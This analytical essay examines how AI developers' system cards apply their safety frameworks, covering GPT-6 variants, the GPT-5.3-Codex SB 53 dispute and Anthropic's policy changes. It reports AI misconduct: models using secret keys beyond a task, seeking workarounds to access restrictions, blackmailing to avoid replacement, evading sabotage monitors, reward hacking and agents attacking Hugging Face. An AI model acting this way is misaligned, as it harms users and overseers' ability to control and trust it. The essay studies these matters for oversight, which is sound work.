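Anthropic has often used a stronger model's capabilities as an upper bound on a weaker model's. It assessed Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 by comparing them with its more capable Mythos models. This is good reasoning for the CB-2 threshold, because if the strongest model can't substitute for a world-leading weapons specialist, a weaker one can't either. It works less well for CB-1, which covers help with known weapons. Knowing that a Mythos model has reached that threshold doesn't show whether an Opus model has, so Anthropic must either test the weaker model or treat it as having reached the threshold too.

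The ceiling is also only as reliable as the assessment of the strongest model. If METR is right that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the automated-research threshold, another model could be weaker than the best of them and still be above the threshold.

The comparison covers only capability. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to vetted organisations but sells Opus models to the public. A weaker model that anyone can use could add more risk than a stronger one available only to a few trusted organisations, so the safeguards for the Opus model need a separate argument.

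A model that is less capable overall can still do better at a particular task. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Astra is the most capable of the three, but Sol did better than Astra on two of the four current tests for Critical capability in biology.

| Test for Critical | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
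|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a virus shell | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.534 |
| Function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Entry of coronaviruses into cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.463 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 | 12.9 |

The differences are small and may be noise, and Sol is well below most of the thresholds. Still, a model's general ranking is a poor guide to its ranking on the Critical tests. That weakens OpenAI's reason for not running them on Luna, which was that they were "not required" because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for High. The High tests mostly measure laboratory troubleshooting, while the Critical tests measure biological design. Luna is a small model, and OpenAI is very likely right that it is below Critical, but a quick run of the Critical tests would have shown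 this directly.

The cyber determination for Sol and Luna has better support, because OpenAI ran its current tests on both. Astra succeeded in up to 31.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws, Sol in 5.5% and Luna in none. In a test of breaking out of restricted environments, Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets, while Sol and Luna defeated one each. These gaps are far too large to be noise. OpenAI also reports that the advisory group recommended treating both models as below Critical.

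For self-improvement, the appendix has results from two tests, compared with five for Astra. OpenAI says both models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the test of finding bugs in research experiments. On the test of making low-level code run faster, Sol did worse than its predecessor and Luna did about the same.

### Safeguards carried over to GPT-6 Sol and Luna

OpenAI writes that it gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna "the same set of safeguards" as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. This can only mean the same design, because internal activity differs between models and OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each one, as it explains elsewhere in the card. A classifier that worked on GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore not work on GPT-6 Sol, and the appendix gives no results for the new classifiers.

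It does give results for the models' own refusals, which changed in both directions.

| Test of the model without other safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber jailbreaks | 59.0% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Safe answers to severe biology requests | 94.3% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Safe answers to cyber requests based on real chats | 98.3% | 95.7% | 95.1% |

OpenAI calls the decline in the last row a modest regression. Sol's share of unsafe answers rose about two and a half times, from 1.7% to 4.3%. The gains against jailbreaks probably matter more for severe harm, since a determined attacker is likely to use a jailbreak. But the premise that safeguards are "at least as strong" is not quite true for the model layer, and for the classifier layer it rests only on OpenAI's statement.

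OpenAI also leaves it unclear whether these models have the new monitor for misaligned actions that it introduced with Astra. In one test, a model doing a browsing task found a message board where other agents seemed to be asking it to do something unauthorised. Among the runs that found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 52%, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol's improvement over its predecessor supports carrying over the old safeguards, but GPT-6 Sol needs the new monitor more than Astra does because it still complied sometimes.

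Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, blocked far fewer cyber requests in early testing than Fable 5.1. When an update changes the safeguards, a developer can't carry over the earlier determination, even if the models are similar.

### Dots and a new way of using Astra

A developer can also change how a model is used without changing the model. On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, takes on recurring work, follows up by email, text message or Slack, and often passes tasks to subagents. OpenAI added a second appendix to the Astra system card for dots.

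OpenAI retested how Astra behaves in this setting but not how dangerous its abilities are.

| Area | Tested for dots? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical capability | No | High, taken from Astra |
| Cybersecurity capability | No | Critical, taken from Astra |
| AI self-improvement | No entry | None |
| Malicious emails | Yes | No successes in 16,600 attack emails, or in 2,638 attempts that an AI attacker refined with feedback |
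| Changes to a task's scope or permissions | Yes, new test | Passed 45 of 49 cases |
| Staying within scope over a series of tasks | Yes, new test | No severe breaches; moderate ones in up to 19.7% of samples |
| Blocking of dangerous cyber requests | Yes | About the same as in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |

Reusing Astra's cybersecurity determination is reasonable because it was already Critical, the highest level, so a new test could not have raised it. The ratings in the other two categories could still rise. An agent that works for days with its own computer is closer than a chatbot to completing a biological threat's engineering cycle alone, which is one route to Critical. An agent that handles recurring work, follows up and delegates also looks more like the assistant engineer in OpenAI's definition of High self-improvement than Astra does when it answers one request at a time, yet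 OpenAI left this category out.

OpenAI's best defence would be that dots add little capability. It writes that persistence and teams of agents are not new, and Astra could already use subagents in Codex. If OpenAI tested Astra at full strength before release, as its framework says it should, then dots are a convenient way to use abilities the company had already measured. This argument is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't make it in the appendix, where it only states that dots run on Astra and repeats Astra's levels.

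The new behavioural tests are more informative. OpenAI gave Astra simulated time budgets from four minutes to a year and found that it ignored warnings at similar rates throughout, in 15.0% to 17.2% of runs. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting is unlike the model's training and that Astra used less of its time there.

The clearest warning comes from a test in which each sample had an opening task, some related tasks and a final task, and what the agent could do often changed without anyone saying so. OpenAI found moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve. If every task carried the same risk, the rate for twelve would have been only about 14%, so the risk per task may grow as the history gets longer. A product that people leave running for months will go far beyond twelve tasks. OpenAI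 found that an explicit reasoning budget improved the twelve-task result, and the final product uses one with a time budget.

None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded, which is reassuring, but they came in only 100 runs, and all the emails in a run faced the same agent. If each run counts as one trial, the result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run. Human testers did get dots to disclose sensitive information, and OpenAI changed its rules for when a dot must ask permission. OpenAI accepts that some known weaknesses remain, but says exploiting them typically takes a lot of setup and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

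OpenAI did reassess the safeguards. It says an internal report informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's determination that the protections were sufficient for the public launch of dots. That sentence, which also appears in the appendix for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, identifies both who advised and who decided, unlike the headline determination for Astra.

### Questions to put to an update's card

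The checkpoint a developer tests, meaning a version of the model saved during training, may not be the one it releases. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI says that three outside groups, Irregular, METR and Apollo Research, all tested the locked version. For the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its cyber tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" and says that it added no training "designed to advance cyber capabilities" afterwards. That statement does not rule out later training with other aims. The extra training data for GPT-5-Codex emphasised a human-like coding style, yet its cyber scores improved significantly.

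After the August update, there were two models called GPT-5.6 Sol, one in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in the update's system card, but a result quoted elsewhere for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could belong to either.

When a developer relies on an earlier assessment to rule out a risk from an updated model, it could state the assessment's age and expiry date, so that readers can tell whether it still applies. METR gave a time limit when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It concluded that further development was unlikely to make two dangerous scenarios possible within six months, unless progress departed sharply from the trend.

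On ExploitGym, a set of software flaws to exploit, OpenAI reports a best score of 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol used far more text to reach its score, and GPT-6 Sol did better at similar lengths. The best scores make the update look weaker, but it may be stronger for an attacker with a fixed budget. This matters because OpenAI's definition of High in cybersecurity concerns removing bottlenecks to operations at scale.

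A system card could state what would make the developer assess the model again. OpenAI has already promised to keep a record of the conditions that would undermine its reasons for accepting a model's risk. If a card listed those conditions, the card for the next update could report whether any had occurred.

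## When a card interprets the framework: the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Sometimes a developer uses a system card to explain what its framework means. OpenAI did this on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. Within five days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and therefore a new California law, by releasing the model without certain protections against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require those protections for this model, citing a note in the card.

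### The requirement and the note

According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework calls for four protections when a model is High in cybersecurity: tighter security, safeguards against misuse once the public can use the model, "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", and help for other organisations' cyber defenders. The dispute is about the third, which is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work while the company's staff use it heavily.

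OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says near the start that the company is treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Near the end, in a passage on internal use, it adds that OpenAI had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of such a model needs misalignment safeguards. OpenAI writes that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model is High in cybersecurity "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promises to make this more explicit in future versions.

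In the same passage, OpenAI says it had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but only after the fact, and concedes that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". So if the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI by its own account did not comply. The Midas Project could make its case largely because OpenAI had published these details.

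### Testing both readings

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards when a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model also has long-range autonomy.

The wording favours the Midas Project. In Nolan's summary, two of the four protections are conditional. The misuse safeguards depend on public release, and the misalignment safeguards depend on heavy internal use. OpenAI evidently knew how to write conditions into the list, and autonomy is not one of them. OpenAI also concedes that a reader could take the text to apply "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded the same.

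OpenAI's best argument is that its condition fits the purpose of the rule. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills is dangerous inside a company because it might copy itself out or sabotage research. It would probably have to work for a long time without help to do either, and a model that can't do that isn't the threat the safeguards are for. Someone drafting the rule from scratch could reasonably include OpenAI's condition.

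But the argument fits awkwardly with the definition of High. One of the two routes to High is automating whole attacks, which requires a model to work through many steps alone. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out either route, including that the model could run a whole attack by itself. Yet it was willing to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Both positions can be right if a whole attack can be short, but OpenAI didn't say how long "long-range" is.

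The timing further weakens OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI had predicted in its November and December 2025 cards that its models would soon reach High in cybersecurity, so it had about eleven weeks to check what the framework would require at that level. Publishing its interpretation in November would have been decent evidence of what it had always meant. A note on release day is much weaker evidence, because a company that had not built the safeguards in time would have wanted to write the same note.

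Overall, the Midas Project's reading fits the framework's text better. OpenAI's reading may be better policy, but if so, OpenAI should have amended the framework before the release.

### What the card showed about autonomy

Even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework, its defence also requires that the model lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI writes that it does "not yet have evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex has the autonomy that self-exfiltration or sabotage would require. It also admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and has "had to lean on proxy evaluations". It names one, TerminalBench, but gives neither the model's score nor the score that would have counted as long-range autonomy.

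A spokesperson gave a fuller answer a few days later. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company as saying that its proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The group's view is the most important evidence on OpenAI's side, but OpenAI left it out of the card's passage on autonomy. It is also an attested claim, and the reasoning behind it is unpublished.

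Other results in the card bear on autonomy, although OpenAI ran most of them for other reasons.

| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | Bearing on long-range autonomy |
|---|---|
| Passed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks; GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 | For: OpenAI says this suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy" |
| Still made progress on hard cyber tasks after "tens of hours" of analysis, according to US government testers | For, though experts were directing the work |
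| Solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench | Against |
| Sometimes stopped early in Irregular's other tests, often to ask for hints or give up, and testers had to resume it | Against |
| Did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on code changes from OpenAI's own repository, and slightly worse at diagnosing research problems | Against a large jump |

The results are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion but don't establish it. The government testers' observation is particularly hard to reconcile with the model lacking long-range autonomy in any ordinary sense. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not show that the new one fell short of long-range autonomy.

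OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated the autonomy capability as absent because it had no firm evidence of it. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. The framework may not require that standard for autonomy, but OpenAI gave no reason for being less careful there, even though the tests for autonomy were worse.

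In the same card, the outside tester Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on its sabotage tests, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of these. Apollo's tests don't measure autonomy either, because the tasks were short and the testers told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo also found low rates of covert deception, which supports OpenAI's view that the immediate danger was small.

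The question came back in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days. The Midas Project's founder told Nolan that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability, since the models involved were newer and hundreds of agents worked together. OpenAI could also reply that a model under test isn't in "large-scale internal deployment", which would shift the dispute to another phrase in the same clause. But the attack does show the practical weakness of OpenAI's condition, because a safeguard required only when a model has long-range autonomy is of little use if the company can't tell when that happens. OpenAI had not published the clearer wording it promised in February by the time of the attack.

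### What SB 53 requires

Before 2026, this dispute would have been about a voluntary promise, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January, five weeks before the release. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out most of the duties, and Nolan adds that developers must follow what they publish.

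| Duty | Who | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Must explain how the company assesses thresholds and applies protections; review at least once a year |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Nothing in the duty settles who interprets an unclear text |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Before releasing a new or substantially modified model; large developers must summarise their safety assessments |
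| Make no materially false statements about compliance | Large developers | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

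The law targets catastrophic risks, which Nolan describes as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Members of the public cannot sue over a breach, but employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

Two of these duties matter for GPT-5.3-Codex. The state could argue that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, but that depends on whose reading of the framework is right. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI made a misleading statement about compliance. The phrase "activating the associated safeguards" might mislead someone who read only the introduction, but OpenAI disclosed its interpretation and the limits of its monitoring in the same document. That disclosure may not excuse the missing safeguards, but it is good evidence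 that OpenAI did not intend to hide their absence. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

The law also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since vague commitments are hard to break. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. She says the compliance document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore not necessarily a breach of the law.

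OpenAI's position was less clear. In February Nolan described the commitments in its framework as legally binding, but in July she called the same framework voluntary. In its February reply in Fortune, OpenAI argued about what the framework meant and did not claim that the framework fell outside SB 53. Three months later OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to address such laws. For later releases, a reader needs to work out which document creates the legal duty before deciding that a missing safeguard is unlawful.

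*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The report notes that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is an argument for more detail, because the state can't check compliance with a clause until someone decides what it means, and so far only OpenAI's interpretation has had any effect.

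### Whether the state has acted

California does not appear to have brought a public case over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California has since sued OpenAI over a different matter. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and filed suit on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also writes that OpenAI admitted to his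 office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The accusation is close to the one the Midas Project made in February, but the caption of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. That may make the state's task easier. To show that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, Bonta can compare them with what happened in July, without first persuading a judge to adopt one reading of the Preparedness Framework. The introduction to the complaint doesn't specify which internal policies he means, so it doesn't show how the state reads the clause on misalignment safeguards.

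Besides civil penalties, Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI has not accepted the charge. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri says that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, even an enforcer with legal powers has so far seen little more than the public can.

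Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also wants SB 53 amended to require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security. Such a rule would apply whether or not a model had long-range autonomy, and a company could not avoid it by arguing that a test isn't a deployment.

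### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

OpenAI reinterpreted its framework without changing the text. A developer can also change the text, and an outsider then has to decide which version to hold the developer to.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would know what the next level of danger looked like before it released a model at the current one. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force, updated eight days earlier, did not define ASL-4, although Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for the model.

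Anthropic called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that an October 2024 revision had redefined each level as a set of safeguards, so Anthropic no longer had to define the next level in advance. It also said that the current policy contained the capability thresholds that would trigger ASL-4. It rejected the suggestion that it could rewrite its promises at will, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose any change and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

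The answer about thresholds is only partly satisfying. Capability thresholds let Anthropic say what it had ruled out. But Obsolete notes that the 2023 promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the next level, and that the 2025 policy had no detailed version of them. Outsiders could read the threshold that Opus 4 had not crossed, but they had no agreed way to judge how close it was.

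The charge that Anthropic acted "quietly" is partly right. It had published its old versions, and its version history linked to a marked-up comparison that covered the change. But the main list of changes there left out the promise's removal, so a reader would have had to open the comparison to find out.

Anthropic did not breach its framework here, so the Opus 4 system card can't be evidence of a breach. According to Anthropic, the duty to define ASL-4 in advance had ended seven months before the release. Anthropic did abandon a promise, and people who had relied on it in 2023 could fairly object.

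### The version in force, and changes near a release

The right test of adherence is therefore the framework text in force on the day of the decision, read as an informed outsider would have read it the day before. Using the earlier reading matters in cases like GPT-5.3-Codex because, if a note in a system card could change the framework's meaning on release day, no developer could ever breach an unclear clause.

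A company judged by the version of its framework in force can comply by changing the rules first. Changes made close to a release therefore need a separate check of whether the model would have failed under the old version.

| Change | Timing | Where the developer announced it | Effect on adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ties misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy | Day of the GPT-5.3-Codex release | Note in the card; framework text unchanged | Probable breach |
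| Anthropic narrows the insiders that ASL-3 security must stop | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | New version of the policy | No breach; the change may have eased the release |
| Anthropic drops the promise to define ASL-4 | Seven months before Claude Opus 4 | New version of the policy, with a marked-up comparison | No breach |
| Anthropic replaces its policy with version 3.0 | 19 days after Claude Opus 4.6 | New version of the policy | None for Opus 4.6, which falls under the old text |

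The second row deserves the most suspicion of Anthropic's three, although the ASL-4 change drew more criticism. Anthropic must have known a good deal by mid-May 2025 about the model it was about to release, while in October 2024 it was probably not writing rules around a particular launch. A late change can still be honest, since companies often discover that a rule is badly drafted only when they first have to apply it. Anthropic published its reason for the insider change, so readers can judge it for themselves.

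Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company under that pressure can relieve it by finding that a model lacks an ability, by reading a clause narrowly or by rewriting the clause. A reader who checks only the capability scores will miss the last two.

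Interpretations are hardest to check when the developer publishes nothing. On 12 February 2026, a week after the GPT-5.3-Codex release, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about evaluations for the update, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed its safety. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. She may be wrong, but a score that nearly tripled looks like a material increase on any reading. OpenAI at least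 put its disputed interpretation in the card, where critics could quote it within days.

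## Alignment and welfare sections that no framework requires

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. Developers publish far more about that danger than their frameworks require. Many cards now have a long alignment chapter on whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. Anthropic also publishes a model welfare chapter on whether the model has interests that deserve protection. Neither chapter began as a framework requirement, so a company could have left both out without breaching its framework. Readers often take a frank alignment chapter as a sign that the company is careful about everything else, but that inference needs checking.

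### What the chapters contain

Alignment chapters cover deception, sabotage, reward hacking and evaluation awareness. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests that a program has to pass. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested, which matters because the model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

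In one simple test, OpenAI gave its models tasks that call for a web search, switched off the search tool, and counted the answers that didn't mention the missing tool. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In another simple test, the model ran into an access restriction partway through office work, and OpenAI checked whether it looked for a workaround. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

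In the largest test in the Astra card, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use of its models, had Astra and Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages. Although Astra's total was lower, it got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

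Sabotage tests measure whether a model told to carry out a hidden harmful task can do so without a monitor noticing, and whether it ever does so unprompted. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reports that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. On deception, a blogger's notes, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), highlight several pages about what Anthropic called the most concerning single example it had seen during training. The Opus 4.5 card also covers cases of deception by omission, including some in which the model left out concerning information about Anthropic.

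Shorter tests of this kind had appeared earlier, such as those for scheming in OpenAI's o1 card of December 2024. The Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025 was the first to cover both alignment and welfare at length. Its best-known finding was that Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

The contents lists of three later Claude cards show how much space Anthropic has given to each subject since.

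| Card | Alignment pages | Welfare pages | Pages on evaluations under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 49 | 4 | 35, including cyber |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 68 | 8 | 38, including cyber |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | 41 | 29 | 23, plus 16 on cyber in a separate chapter |

### Which parts a framework now requires

The abstract of the Opus 4.5 card lists the alignment and welfare assessments separately from the evaluations that Anthropic's policy required. Version 2 of the policy required an argument about misalignment only once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic judged that no model had reached that point.

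Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made high-stakes misalignment a standing category, which Anthropic covers in its risk reports. The Opus 5 card therefore includes an "alignment risk update" of about three pages in its policy chapter, separate from the 41-page alignment chapter. Even those three pages may be more than the policy required, because Anthropic judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed.

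OpenAI's framework doesn't require the tests in Astra's alignment chapter, but OpenAI's safeguard determination now depends on them, because alignment training is the company's main protection against unauthorised action by the model. OpenAI also says it has introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before wider internal use, but it doesn't give the pass mark. Google DeepMind's framework covers unauthorised action by a model only in an exploratory way, but that was enough for Google to test Gemini 2.5 Pro for it.

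No developer's framework requires anything about welfare.

### Whether frankness signals good practice

Publishing an unflattering result usually hurts a company, because journalists quote it, critics and regulators can use it, and customers may hesitate. A company that tested only for show would have little reason to look for such results and even less to publish them. So a card with many of them probably comes from a company whose staff test seriously and whose marketing department doesn't decide what gets published. Such a company, the argument goes, probably carries out the required steps seriously too.

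An alignment section that reports unflattering findings is strong evidence that the company ran the alignment tests, since a company has little reason to invent a finding that its model hides things from monitors. It is much weaker evidence that the company followed the steps its framework requires, because different people may have done that work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had separate teams evaluating the model for biology, cyber and AI research, so a frank alignment section is only indirect evidence of how well those teams worked.

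Suppose that 50% of developers that took a required step would publish a frank alignment chapter, as would 40% of those that skipped it. If a reader was 80% confident that a company took the step, seeing such a chapter should raise that confidence to about 83%. These figures are invented, but the real ratio between the two rates is probably also small, because a company can be sincerely interested in alignment research and still rush a test of its model's weapons capabilities.

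The disclosures may also hurt developers less than they seem to. Alarming results can be good publicity, because a model that schemes sounds clever. The blackmail finding drew a lot of attention to Opus 4, and some of it must have come from people impressed by what the model could do.

Dull failures are better signals for this reason. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 often stated answers confidently when it was unsure, and that it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Neither finding helps sell the model. Anthropic also corrected the Opus 4.5 card, where it had written that it trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, when it had used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. Anthropic recorded this embarrassing mistake even though it didn't change the reported scores, which came from a separate set that Anthropic hadn't trained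 on.

The chapters also contain flattering headlines. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that scoring well on the developer's own automated tests is different from being aligned, and he quotes critics who disliked the shorter claim, "most aligned model", in Anthropic's publicity. The card's wording is more careful. But better scores don't mean lower risk. Anthropic assessed the alignment risk from Claude Sonnet 5 as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, says this can happen because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques.

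A long voluntary chapter can also draw attention away from a thin required one. The Astra card covers alignment and monitoring in great detail but doesn't give the indicative threshold behind OpenAI's rule-out for AI self-improvement. The Opus 5 card is a less clear case. Its required section on misalignment is short partly because the long voluntary chapter supplies the evidence for it, which is a sensible way to organise a document.

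The most serious objection is that developers choose the tests. OpenAI built at least two of Astra's alignment tests after it had finished training the model, so it can't have trained Astra on them, but it still decided what to test and what to publish. It designed its honeypot test after the attack on Hugging Face, so the test addresses a failure that was already well known. On 9 September it also removed a plot comparing how much models reason about being graded or monitored, saying that this would reduce confusion. That may well be the reason, but readers of the current card can no longer see the plot and judge for themselves.

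In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's 150-page Opus 4.5 card with Google's brief one for Gemini 3 Pro and complains that both describe some tests without giving the results, though Google does so more often.

The people or models judging the results may share the developer's blind spots. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated the model's awareness of tests and that monitors can't catch reasoning the model never writes down. It adds that most of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect only shared assumptions. The post praises Anthropic's honesty and says its criticisms show that some verdicts are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

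Anthropic had a model review the Opus 5 alignment assessment before release, but the reviewer, Claude Mythos 5, was from the same family. According to Mowshowitz, its two main objections were that Anthropic had understated how often Opus 5 retracted confident claims and had done little testing of many agents working together. Anthropic then corrected the understatement. The lack of testing was serious because Anthropic released Opus 5 less than two weeks after hundreds of OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face together. OpenAI admits to a similar gap in the Astra card, where none of its measurements show how readily agents working for the same user communicate with each other, although it had noticed them doing so in internal testing.

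### Three tests for a disclosure

Three tests help separate disclosures that are evidence about procedure from those that are only interesting: whether the disclosure put the developer at a disadvantage, whether it is specific enough to contradict or to compare with the next card, and whether it affected a decision. The last test is the most relevant to adherence, because the purpose of a framework is to change what a company does.

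Anthropic's promise to write sabotage risk reports does well on all of them. In November 2025, Anthropic explained in the Opus 4.5 card that crossing its threshold for AI research would require stronger security, which Opus 4.5 already had, and an argument that the model was aligned, or monitored, well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic judged that the model was below the threshold, but its benchmark results came close to indicating otherwise. It therefore promised to write reports meeting the second requirement for later models whether or not they had crossed the threshold, so that it could comply "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

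Anthropic thus gave outsiders a document to read in place of a judgement they couldn't check. Anthropic had to publish a detailed account of how its own model might undermine the company, but the promise didn't cover Opus 4.5. Anthropic had published a sabotage report on Opus 4 but had done only a preliminary alignment audit of Opus 4.5. It asked readers to accept that it could make at least as strong an argument for the newer model.

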